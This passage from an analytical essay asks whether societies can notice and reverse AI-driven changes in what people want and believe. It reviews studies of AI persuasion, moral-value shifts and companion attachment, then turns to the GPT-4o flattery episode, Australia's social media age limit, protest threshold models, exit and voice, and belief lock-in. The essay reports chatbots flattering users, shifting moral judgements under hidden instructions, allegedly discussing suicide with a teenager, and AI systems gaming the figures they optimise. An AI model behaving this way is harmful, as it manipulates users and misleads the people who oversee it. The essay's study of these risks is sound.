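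A real system with an incentive to change Bob would still have to find a way of doing so, while his friends and his own experience were influencing him too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model some of these other influences mathematically. Each simulated person has an AI assistant that estimates the person's values from past behaviour. The person's values drift a little at random and also move towards their neighbours' values, the values that would suit current circumstances, and the assistant's estimate. The assistant therefore pulls people only towards values they used to hold.

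Let circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, let people learn from them at rate *w*, let the assistant pull people towards its estimate with strength *α*, and let it update that estimate at rate *λ*. For one person with no random drift, the values eventually trail behind circumstances by a constant distance:

*v*(*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*).

Without an assistant the lag would be *v*/*w*, so the assistant multiplies it by 1 + *α*/*λ*. By default *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, which doubles the lag. Raising *α* to 0.5 makes the lag six times as long as it would be without an assistant.

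The simulated people also use their assistants more when the assistants agree with them, regardless of how well things turn out. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a trust trap, in which a person and an assistant go wrong together and neither gives the other a reason to stop. When circumstances changed suddenly in one simulation, people with strong assistants (*α* = 0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using them heavily. The researchers describe this population as trapped.

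But the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. In the simplified equations with the other default rates, about 37 per cent of the gap remains at that point, and about 5 per cent after 375 steps. This looks like a long delay, and the trap may partly reflect when the simulation stopped. People recover because the model assumes they never stop learning from their circumstances, which is close to assuming the counterargument's first two premises. If AI also brought *w* down to zero, they would never recover. The model contains no data about real people, so it can't show which outcome is more likely.

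### Opinions shift, and mostly shift back

The largest experiments concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models. Each model tried to persuade its partner of a position on one of 707 political issues, in a conversation averaging nine minutes. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and afterwards. The most persuasive ordinary version of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o raised agreement with its position by almost 12 points more than in the control group.

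The methods that worked best were fairly simple. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked better than telling them to appeal to morals or tell stories, and models tended to be more persuasive under strategies that led them to make more checkable claims. Telling them about the person they were talking to added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

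A follow-up a year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still beat them by 4.6 points, and it beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When the goal was to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI raised more than three times as much as canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

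The advantage seems to come mostly from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short messages slowly, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The researchers also found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

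The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

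In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If opinions kept fading at that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet about 15 per cent did in the other study. The comparison is tentative because the studies used different issues and models, but it suggests that most of a shift disappears quickly and a small part lasts. If those small parts added up, seven conversations would leave a lasting shift about as large as the immediate effect of one. They may well not add up, because people who have already moved have less room to move further and will hear the other side between conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs testing.

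*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment with about 600 people in which spoken conversations with AI shifted opinions even when nobody had told the AI to change them. People may also act without a matching change of opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. An opinion survey could therefore miss some of AI's effect on behaviour.

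### Moral judgements and values

Most of the persuasion in the large experiments came from information, so much of the change they measured was probably in what people believed rather than what they wanted.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals pursued for the sake of something else, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or achievement. The abstract values tend to last longest. This division helps because the word "values" in a study's title can refer to something much shallower.

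In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job. A chatbot then discussed some of the cases with them, with hidden instructions to make them more lenient about acts they had rated above 5 and stricter about acts they had rated below 5. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 where it encouraged leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where it encouraged strictness. Two weeks later, the changes were at least as large among the 47 who came back. Participants found the manipulative chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

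But when people rate the same thing twice, very high and very low first ratings tend to move towards the middle, because some of them were partly accidental, and this chatbot always pushed in that direction. The neutral chatbot's cases are a poor check on this because they started near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled the problem out, but a design that sometimes pushed high ratings higher would have been more convincing. They also measured verdicts on the cases people had discussed, and a person can become more forgiving about one manager without caring less about fairness. They found little consistent change even in how severely people wanted to punish the same acts.

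*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found a different result using a questionnaire designed to measure values. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, most participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers had told the models to help people think and not to recommend anything. Even so, participants who had talked to any of the three models then gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to concern for others. The shift was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, a small to medium effect.

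The shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI. So a short conversation may change which values a person has in mind without changing the values themselves. This is still worrying if people consult AI at every important decision, because the temporary shift would be there each time. It is also slightly alarming that three companies' models moved people in the same direction, since switching between them would not avoid the shift.

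### A month of daily conversations

The best evidence that AI can create a want comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one language model that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. The researchers varied the friendliness in small steps by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. The friendliest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about their own experiences, while the least friendly were cold and formal. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

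At first, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the friendly versions and found the cold ones more engaging than before. But people who had talked to friendly versions were sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Of all participants, 23 per cent came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person will follow this pattern.

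Because the trial assigned the friendly version at random, that version very probably caused the difference in how much people wanted companionship from AI. If a survey found that people with AI companions wanted more of it, they might simply have been lonely to begin with. The effect in the trial is small, though, and was measured by what people said they intended to do. The trial also ended when the daily conversations did, so it can't show how long the effect would have lasted.

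The friendly versions made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression or general wellbeing. This is a difficulty for the counterargument, because a want grew for four weeks while scores on the health questionnaires hardly changed. The want may have done no harm. Or the harm may take longer than a month to appear, or may consist of evenings that people might have spent with friends, which a wellbeing score would reflect only slowly.

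Two other month-long studies add limited evidence. In a four-week trial of 981 people (Fang 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*), those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed possible fake news with an AI over a month. The share of their contributions that agreed with the AI rose from 20.9 to 28.5 per cent, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7 per cent. Agreeing more often was sensible if the AI was usually right, but participants didn't get better at spotting fake news on their own.

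*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) contains conversations in which 770 Italian adults each discussed one topic with an AI once a week for four weeks. The data should help researchers study the effects of repeated conversations. However, everyone in the study talked to an AI, and participants reported how far their own opinions had changed, so it will be hard to separate the AI's influence from the effect of thinking about a topic such as climate change for a month.

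None of these experiments followed anyone for a full year. None found that people cared less about staying alive, being healthy or having enough money, and none measured whether people had become willing to accept a loss of those things. The experiments also studied individuals surrounded by others who were not taking part. If AI influenced a person's friends and family in the same way at the same time, fewer of them would counter its influence on her, and the shifts might fade more slowly. Testing this would be hard without deliberately exposing a whole community.

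### GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. They posted examples of it praising absurd business plans or congratulating someone on stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought the changes together had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it.

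This is roughly the incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe, although three days was hardly long enough to change what anyone wanted. The correction was very quick. It happened because people found the flattery ridiculous, much as Anne Dantzig laughed at the vinegar. The figures OpenAI was watching had supported the update. More skilful flattery might not have seemed ridiculous.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI gave the old model back to paying subscribers. This time the company reversed its decision because of what users wanted, and GPT-4o may have helped create that demand. The protests alone can't show whether it did, because some users had built their work around the model and may have had ordinary reasons to prefer it, and others may have been lonely before they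 ever used it. Kirk and colleagues' trial makes it more believable that a warm model can produce some of this attachment, but it tested a different model in much shorter conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be about 1.2 million of some 800 million people.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discussed methods with him. In November, seven more lawsuits followed in California, four of them over suicides. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death. He died two weeks before the flattering update was released, so his parents' case concerns how GPT-4o behaved before then. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls. The timing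 suggests that the lawsuit had some influence, although the company said the work was already under way.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In *Retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI o4-mini in ChatGPT* (2026), it said it did so because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and because newer models offered more of the warmth its admirers had missed. It did not give the deaths as a reason. They may have influenced the decision, but the date alone doesn't show that they did, so it would be a mistake to count the retirement as a case of deaths forcing a company to withdraw a product.

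The 0.1 per cent figure doesn't show that the attachment had worn off either. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, and they had to select it in place of a newer default. Some people who had loved it may have transferred their affection to its successors. OpenAI could remove the model despite the remaining protests because the people who objected were few and had no say in the decision. A company that wanted to undo a harmful attachment might be able to do the same, but OpenAI would have had a much weaker motive to remove the model if half of its customers had been attached to it.

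### Australia's age limit

Recommendation algorithms have had far longer than chatbots to influence what people want, and Australia has tried to undo some of that influence by law. Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under sixteen from holding accounts. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and their parents face no penalty.

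Supporters of the limit cited bullying, contact from predatory adults, lost sleep, videos that promote eating disorders or violence, and rising anxiety and depression among teenagers. In a survey published in 2025 by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, about seven in ten children aged 10 to 15 had come across harmful content online. Nobody seriously disputes that some children have been bullied or groomed on these platforms.

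Researchers dispute whether social media caused the general decline in teenagers' mental health. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are largely to blame. Another psychologist, Candice Odgers, replied in *Nature* that studies have mostly found small or mixed effects, and that being troubled may lead teenagers to use social media more. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing. A small average association is compatible with serious harm to a minority, but it makes it harder to believe that social media explains most of the decline.

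Australia acted before anyone had settled whether it was blaming the right cause. If Haidt is right, this was a correction, made more than a decade after the harm began. If Odgers is right, the loss was real but the country may have treated the wrong cause, which is the failure described in the fifth of the six steps.

Many of the young people objected. Two fifteen-year-olds asked the High Court to strike the law down, arguing that it restricted their freedom to communicate about politics. Others moved to apps that the law did not yet cover, or tried to get past the age checks. They may have resisted because the platforms had shaped what they wanted, or simply because they valued talking to their friends.

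In January 2026 eSafety reported that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. There are about two million Australians aged 10 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts. The figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, since a child can open a new account under a false age or watch many videos without one. Nor does it measure whether anyone became happier or slept better. To find that out, researchers need a comparison group, as Doll and Hill needed men who didn't smoke. They could compare fifteen-year-olds with sixteen-year-olds, but these are often friends, so when the younger ones leave Instagram, it changes for the older ones too.

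Adults imposed the limit, and 77 per cent of Australians supported it in a YouGov poll in November 2024. Most of the people who voted for the politicians who passed it had grown up before social media existed. They could compare their children's childhoods with their own, and they had the power to act on the comparison. The next generation of Australian parents will have grown up with these platforms and may be less inclined to see anything wrong.

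## Do disagreement, holdouts and exit keep dissent alive?

The next generation of Australian parents will not all agree about social media, and the third premise of the counterargument depends on such differences.

Jedlička also relies on them. He thinks ordinary social processes would supply the opposing feedback that gradual AI scenarios leave out. One is mobilisation, in which people come to share an explanation of what is happening to them and organise around it. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects more of this because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise.

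Another process is reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm's name for the urge to regain a freedom that seems threatened. People who grow up with AI systems that watch and guide them like a parent may rebel. Others may come to prefer AI to human company, and people whose jobs depend on AI would have reasons to defend it. Jedlička therefore expects conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" rather than a general revolt.

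He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strict AI laws and strong protection for workers, the Chinese state controls the technology and what people may say about it, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules. AI may spread at different speeds and with different results in each place, so people in some countries could see what had gone wrong in others. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, describe a "global and permanent" disempowerment.

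These are good reasons to expect resistance, but they don't show that it would succeed. Parliament made breaking textile machines a capital crime in 1812, and the machines stayed. The farm labourers had more success, since threshing machines did not return on the old scale, according to Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the period Jedlička cites. Jedlička warns that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that societies which escaped earlier traps may not be as lucky with AI. He gives no probabilities, so his argument describes more possible futures but doesn't show that the bad ones are unlikely.

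### A hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before he will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 starts alone by breaking a window. The second joins because one person is rioting, the third because two are, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

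If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others to act. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

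The same applies to a peaceful protest against an AI system. One person willing to go first might start it, but it might stop if one other person became slightly more cautious. Someone could therefore prevent the protest without changing what most people think.

How much people differ can matter more than what they want on average. In another of Granovetter's examples, the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If people are very alike, almost nobody starts rioting. As their differences grow, the number of rioters rises slowly to about 6, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the average, passes about 12.2. AI that made people slightly more alike could therefore prevent a protest without making them any more content, while a slight change in the other direction could set one off.

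Granovetter also considers the influence of friends. Suppose a man will join once half the crowd has joined, and 48 of the 100 have. If they are all strangers to him, he stays out. But if 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of them have joined, and each friend counts double, he reacts as though 63 out of 120 had joined, or 52.5 per cent, and he joins too. If an AI companion had replaced most of those friends, he might have stayed out.

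One failed protest shows little about how much discontent there is. Granovetter supposes that a city's people have evenly spread thresholds for joining a riot and that crowds of 100 gather at random. In about half of those crowds, nobody riots or only one person does, because the few people needed at the start happen to be elsewhere. The next crowd may include them. If each gathering independently has a 10 per cent chance of growing large, the chance that at least one of ten does is about 65 per cent. This helps the counterargument, provided that people can keep gathering.

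Real people are also less rigid than the people in the square. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let each simulated person sometimes act a little early or late. In one version, people make such errors about 3 per cent of the time on average, but much more often when they are near their threshold. Someone waiting for two others has a 45 per cent chance of joining after seeing only one, so the missing person in Granovetter's second crowd hardly matters. Macy and Evtushenko found that this randomness made the outcome more predictable and could start a protest in a group with nobody willing to go first.

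Randomness would not bridge a large gap in thresholds, though. Suppose AI persuaded everyone with a threshold below 30 to wait for 30 others. With the same amount of randomness, the chance of anybody acting in a given round would be only about 8 per cent, and one person acting alone would hardly make the rest more likely to join. Granovetter takes people's preferences as given, but preference shaping could change them. To prevent collective action, it would probably have to discourage many of the boldest people, not just one.

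### Objectors who keep quiet

Some people who object to a government pretend that they don't. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why revolutions surprise people. Those who dislike a government hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak, which makes the opposition look weaker still. If a small event then makes the opposition seem slightly stronger, a few more people speak up, and support for the government can collapse. Kuran said in an interview with the magazine Persuasion that Lenin told an audience he would never see the great revolution, only weeks before the Russian Revolution began in February 1917.

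A society that looks content after decades of AI influence might therefore still contain many objectors. But pretence may not preserve dissent for long. Kuran's later paper, *The Unthinkable and the Unthought* (1993), argues that views people dare not express tend to disappear altogether. People take many of their opinions from what others seem to believe, and they seldom think about questions their parents treated as settled, so a view that one generation dares not express may not occur to the next.

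Kuran distinguishes between hard beliefs, which come from a person's own observation and reasoning, and soft beliefs, which rest only on what other people seem to think. This suggests that dissent based on hard beliefs would last longer. A hungry woman knows she is hungry whatever her neighbours say. But the belief that ordinary people should decide how their country develops is probably soft for most people who hold it, and it could die out if nobody mentioned it for fifty years.

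The psychologist Solomon Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, described experiments in which a single dissenter made people much less likely to go along with a wrong majority. Participants had to pick which of three lines matched another line, an easy task, after hearing several other people answer. Those people were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. According to FORRT's *Conformity*, a summary of the research, participants followed the others into error 32 per cent of the time, but only 5 per cent of the time when one of the others gave the correct answer. In another version, participants still made far fewer mistakes when the dissenter chose a line that was more wrong than the majority's choice.

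In one version of the experiment, the ally gave correct answers for six rounds and then joined the majority. Participants went back to conforming about a third of the time, according to Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016). They conformed less than that when he instead left the room for an appointment. Having had an ally may still make it easier to disagree after he leaves, but it doesn't if he changes sides.

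An AI assistant could presumably act as either the ally or the majority in Asch's experiments. A flattering chatbot that agreed with a lonely dissenter might keep her dissent alive, but it might also do the same for many people whose views are unfounded. If millions of assistants all expressed the majority view, dissenters might feel more alone than they do now. Asch's participants could see the right answer for themselves, so his results show how to get people to say what they already believe, but not how to revive a belief they have lost.

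A determined minority can sometimes change the majority's behaviour too. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups. Pairs of people saw a photograph of a face and each proposed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used a different name. These newcomers usually got everyone to switch when they made up about a quarter or more of a group, but failed when they made up less.

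A threshold of one person in four is encouraging for dissenters because it is well below a majority. But the participants didn't care what the face was called, and they had a financial reason to switch as soon as enough others did, so it might take more than a quarter to change a custom that people love or profit from. Centola and colleagues also point out that the critical size varies with the situation, for instance with how many past encounters people take into account. And a minority that never gives way doesn't have to be made up of sincere people, since a company or government could supply one by running enough automated accounts.

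### The Amish

Some objectors live apart instead of trying to persuade anyone. About 400,000 Amish, members of a traditional Christian group, live in North America, up from about 5,000 in 1900. They travel by horse and buggy and mostly do without mains electricity, and each church district decides which new devices its members may use. Around 85 per cent of their children join the church as adults. A century of cars, television and advertising has not ended their way of life, so some communities could quite plausibly keep AI at a distance for as long.

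But the Amish haven't stopped anyone else from driving. They rarely seek converts, and most of them don't vote. If cars had turned out to be a terrible mistake, the Amish would have preserved the knowledge of how to live without them, but their neighbours would still have had to decide to give up driving.

Holdouts can help other people discover what is harming them, as the few non-smokers in London's hospitals did. In 2016 Michelle Stein and colleagues compared Amish children with children of the Hutterites, a religious group with similar ancestry that farms with modern machinery. About 5 per cent of the Amish schoolchildren had asthma, as did about 21 per cent of the Hutterite schoolchildren. Experiments on mice suggested that something in the dust from Amish homes, probably microbes, was part of the reason for the difference. The comparison was useful to doctors because they already thought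 asthma was worth preventing.

Communities like this survive partly because more powerful people leave them alone. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* that the state could not force Amish parents to send their children to high school. The opposite ruling might have greatly weakened the community. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) recounts how a papal crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, between 1209 and 1229, and how the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

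### Leaving East Germany

When a firm or a country gets worse, people can leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman named these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had been puzzled that the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had moved to the lorries. The railway didn't suffer much from losing them, because it could rely on public money, and it no longer had to listen to their complaints.

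Exit therefore corrects an organisation only if the organisation minds losing people, and exit may remove those who would have complained most effectively. Loyalty can help by keeping them long enough to complain. A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings could have the same problem as the railway. If people who dislike what it is doing to them stop using it, the remaining ratings will come from people who like it, and the chatbot will appear to be improving.

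East Germany at first seemed to fit this theory very well. The approximate figures below cover people who moved from East to West Germany.

| Period | People who left | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 to August 1961 | 2.7 million | 220,000 |
| August 1961 to 1988 | 600,000 | 22,000 |
| 1989 | 344,000 | 344,000 |

By 1961, about one in seven East Germans had left, many of them young and well educated. The government responded to this serious, measurable loss by building the Berlin Wall to stop people leaving, rather than by giving them a reason to stay. It then used emigration to get rid of critics. It stripped the singer Wolf Biermann of his citizenship in 1976 while he was on tour in the West, and it let West Germany buy the freedom of more than 30,000 political prisoners. Opposition movements grew in Poland and Czechoslovakia, whose dissidents had nowhere comparable to go, while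 East Germany's remained small.

In 1989 exit had the opposite effect and strengthened protest in East Germany, and Hirschman revised his theory in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993). Hungary had begun to dismantle its border fence with Austria that spring, and in September it let East Germans cross freely. Tens of thousands left, which showed those who remained how many others were discontented. In Leipzig some demonstrators had been chanting "We want out". Others began to chant "We are staying here", which threatened the government more. About 70,000 people marched there on 9 October, and perhaps 300,000 two weeks later. The Wall opened on 9 November.

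Hirschman concluded that exit and voice can reinforce each other as well as compete. Private departures had removed opponents a few at a time over many years, but a public mass departure revealed how many there were. This resembles Kuran's explanation, since the emigrants made a hidden opinion visible. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) compared East German counties and found that protest tended to rise with emigration up to a point and then fall, probably because so many potential protesters had left that their networks broke up.

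The earlier history fits the theory less neatly. Around 330,000 people left East Germany in 1953, more than in almost any other year, but exit did not silence dissent. Hundreds of thousands of East Germans went on strike or demonstrated that June, until Soviet tanks put down the protests. If the Soviet army had not decided to stay in its barracks in 1989, that year's departures and marches might have ended very differently.

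East Germans also had an unusually good place to go. West Germany spoke their language, gave them citizenship and helped them to find homes. Many could watch its television at home. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found that people who could receive it were more satisfied with life and with the East German regime than people around Dresden, where the signal did not reach. Kern and Hainmueller suggest that viewers used it mainly as entertainment. Although the broadcasts let viewers compare the two countries every evening, they seem to have made life under the regime more bearable for many of them.

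### When everywhere is much the same

If every country depended on the same kind of AI in the same way, people would have no different country to move to or compare with their own.

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) that cultures already tend to drift in harmful directions, with nothing to stop them. Cultures can improve as species do, if there are many of them and the ones with harmful customs tend to die out. A few centuries ago the world had a great many small peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war destroyed some of them. Most people now belong to a few very large cultures that share many of their values, and these are so rich and peaceful that a bad custom seldom destroys one. Customs also change faster than they used to. Hanson's main example of harmful drift is the fall in birth rates below the level that would keep the population stable.

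He expects groups such as the Amish, who have many children and keep to themselves, eventually to replace the rest. The Amish population has been doubling about every twenty years, and if that continued, it would match the present population of the United States in a little under two centuries. Few populations grow so fast for so long, so this is an illustrative calculation, not a forecast. Such growth would correct the society in a sense, but by replacing people rather than changing their minds. It would also be slow. At the illustrative risk of 2 per cent a year used earlier, the chance that nothing irreversible happened in the meantime would be about 2 per cent.

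Hanson's account is hard to test. War and famine may have destroyed many cultures with good customs, and, as in Japan, what helps a group survive does not necessarily make its members' lives go well. But his point about numbers holds without the rest of the theory. If one of a thousand separate cultures adopts a bad idea, there are 999 others to learn from, which would not be true of a single world culture.

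MacAskill goes further and asks whether societies might stop changing altogether. He gives several reasons why no regime has lasted forever. Inventions, floods, droughts and diseases have upset old arrangements. Rivals have conquered or outcompeted one another, and rulers have died, leaving power to people with other ideas. He thinks advanced AI might remove each of these causes of change. A civilisation might eventually invent nearly everything it could, and it might predict and manage most natural disasters. A single power might dominate the world, or defence might become so much easier than attack that no country could overturn another. Rulers who could live indefinitely, or leave copies of an AI to enforce their wishes, would not need successors.

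He also expects that most minds created in such a future would be artificial, and that someone would choose their preferences. People might be able to choose their own children's preferences too. A dictator could then have citizens who sincerely supported him because somebody had designed them to. Forethought's essay argues that he wouldn't need to spy on them if he knew for certain that they would never rebel. Such complete preference shaping would undermine the third premise, which assumes that every generation will produce some people who disagree, whether or not anyone wants them to.

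Such a regime might not need all of these powers at the start. MacAskill suggests that leaders who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure themselves for another twenty, and then for forty. The effect is similar to having a chance of correction that shrinks every year. If the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in the first period and that chance halves in each later period, it has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

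All of this depends on technology that doesn't yet exist, and MacAskill says he is not confident that it will happen. He estimates that events this century will settle only about a third of the uncertainty over how good the long-run future will be. Still, his argument shows that the long record of regimes falling is weaker evidence than it looks, because the causes of their fall might not last.

### Is AI making people think alike?

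*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how uniformity could arise by accident, without a dictator. People tell an AI system what they believe, and the system learns from them and repeats the average back. Each person takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. They tell the system so, and it passes on their greater confidence, so everyone keeps counting the same evidence again.

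In their mathematical model, a group tries to estimate some fixed quantity. Each member keeps making new but imprecise observations of it. Let *N* be the number of members, of whom one is an AI and the rest are people who talk only to the AI. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of *λ*₂, where 1 would mean trusting it as much as one's own. The group settles on a false answer if

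(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1.

With 100 people and one AI, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1. Below the limit, everyone eventually finds the truth. Above it, confidence from repetition grows exponentially while confidence from new observations grows only steadily, so the new observations soon count for almost nothing. This seriously challenges the counterargument, because people keep noticing new evidence but still don't change their minds.

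But a false answer in this model can still be close to the truth. The group settles on roughly an average of what everyone observed early on, and with a hundred observers that average will usually be quite accurate. The danger is greater if the truth changes afterwards, which the model doesn't include. Suppose 100 villagers correctly agree that their river is clean, and a factory begins to pollute it ten years later. If they are already certain, a few dead fish will not change their minds. Once enough fish had died, real villagers might notice that their certainty made no sense, but the people in the model never question how they became so sure. Qiu and colleagues also say that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, could prevent lock-in.

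They then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum. Another copy played an expert who, unknown to the others, only summarised their opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one extreme. On one topic, the average moved from near the middle of the scale to about 0.9 out of 1. However, the simulated people had no new evidence to consider, and a language model told to trust an expert may be much easier to sway than a person.

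The real-world evidence came from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, focusing on ideas about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes for which they had data. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of a new version's effect pointed towards less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

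Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not sure why the drops occurred. Their measure depends mainly on which ideas come up, and two people who ask about abortion from opposite sides may mention many of the same ideas. A fall in the variety of ideas therefore does not necessarily mean that people disagree less.

Later work gives more reason to think that the models themselves are alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models open-ended requests of the sort that real users make. When they asked 25 of the models for a metaphor about time, nearly all the answers described it as a river or a weaver. If the models' moral and political advice is also this similar, switching to another company's assistant would be a poor form of exit.

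Experiments have given mixed results on whether using AI makes people think more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that short stories by writers who had received ideas from AI resembled one another more than stories by writers who had not. But Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) showed more than 800 participants ideas from earlier participants, so that any tendency to converge could build up, and found that people's ideas became more varied as a group when many of the examples came from ChatGPT. Both experiments used creative tasks, and neither measured whether anyone stopped holding an unpopular opinion.

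Averages of this kind may also miss the people who matter most for correction. In Granovetter's square, the outcome depended on the one or two people with the lowest thresholds. AI could make most people's opinions more alike but leave a few stubborn objectors untouched, or it could persuade those few to wait without changing the average variety of opinion. Comparing only the average before and after would show a loss of variety in the first case and no change in the second.

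## Can the figures for health, wealth and security be captured?

Clarke argues that a society can't count on bad figures to alert it. He says healthcare statistics, GDP and people's reported sense of security will look great, because those are the figures the AI systems are working to improve.

Some of the good figures might be accurate, since a system told to lengthen lives could do so. Whether accurate figures could still hide other losses is a separate question. Clarke's reply is most damaging where it involves capture of a measure. People have long captured measures without AI by changing how they classify cases, shifting their effort to the moment of measurement, and falsifying or withholding records.

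Most of the cases below are about deaths, the measure Sen recommended, even though deaths should be the hardest of these outcomes to disguise.

### Patients who were expected to die

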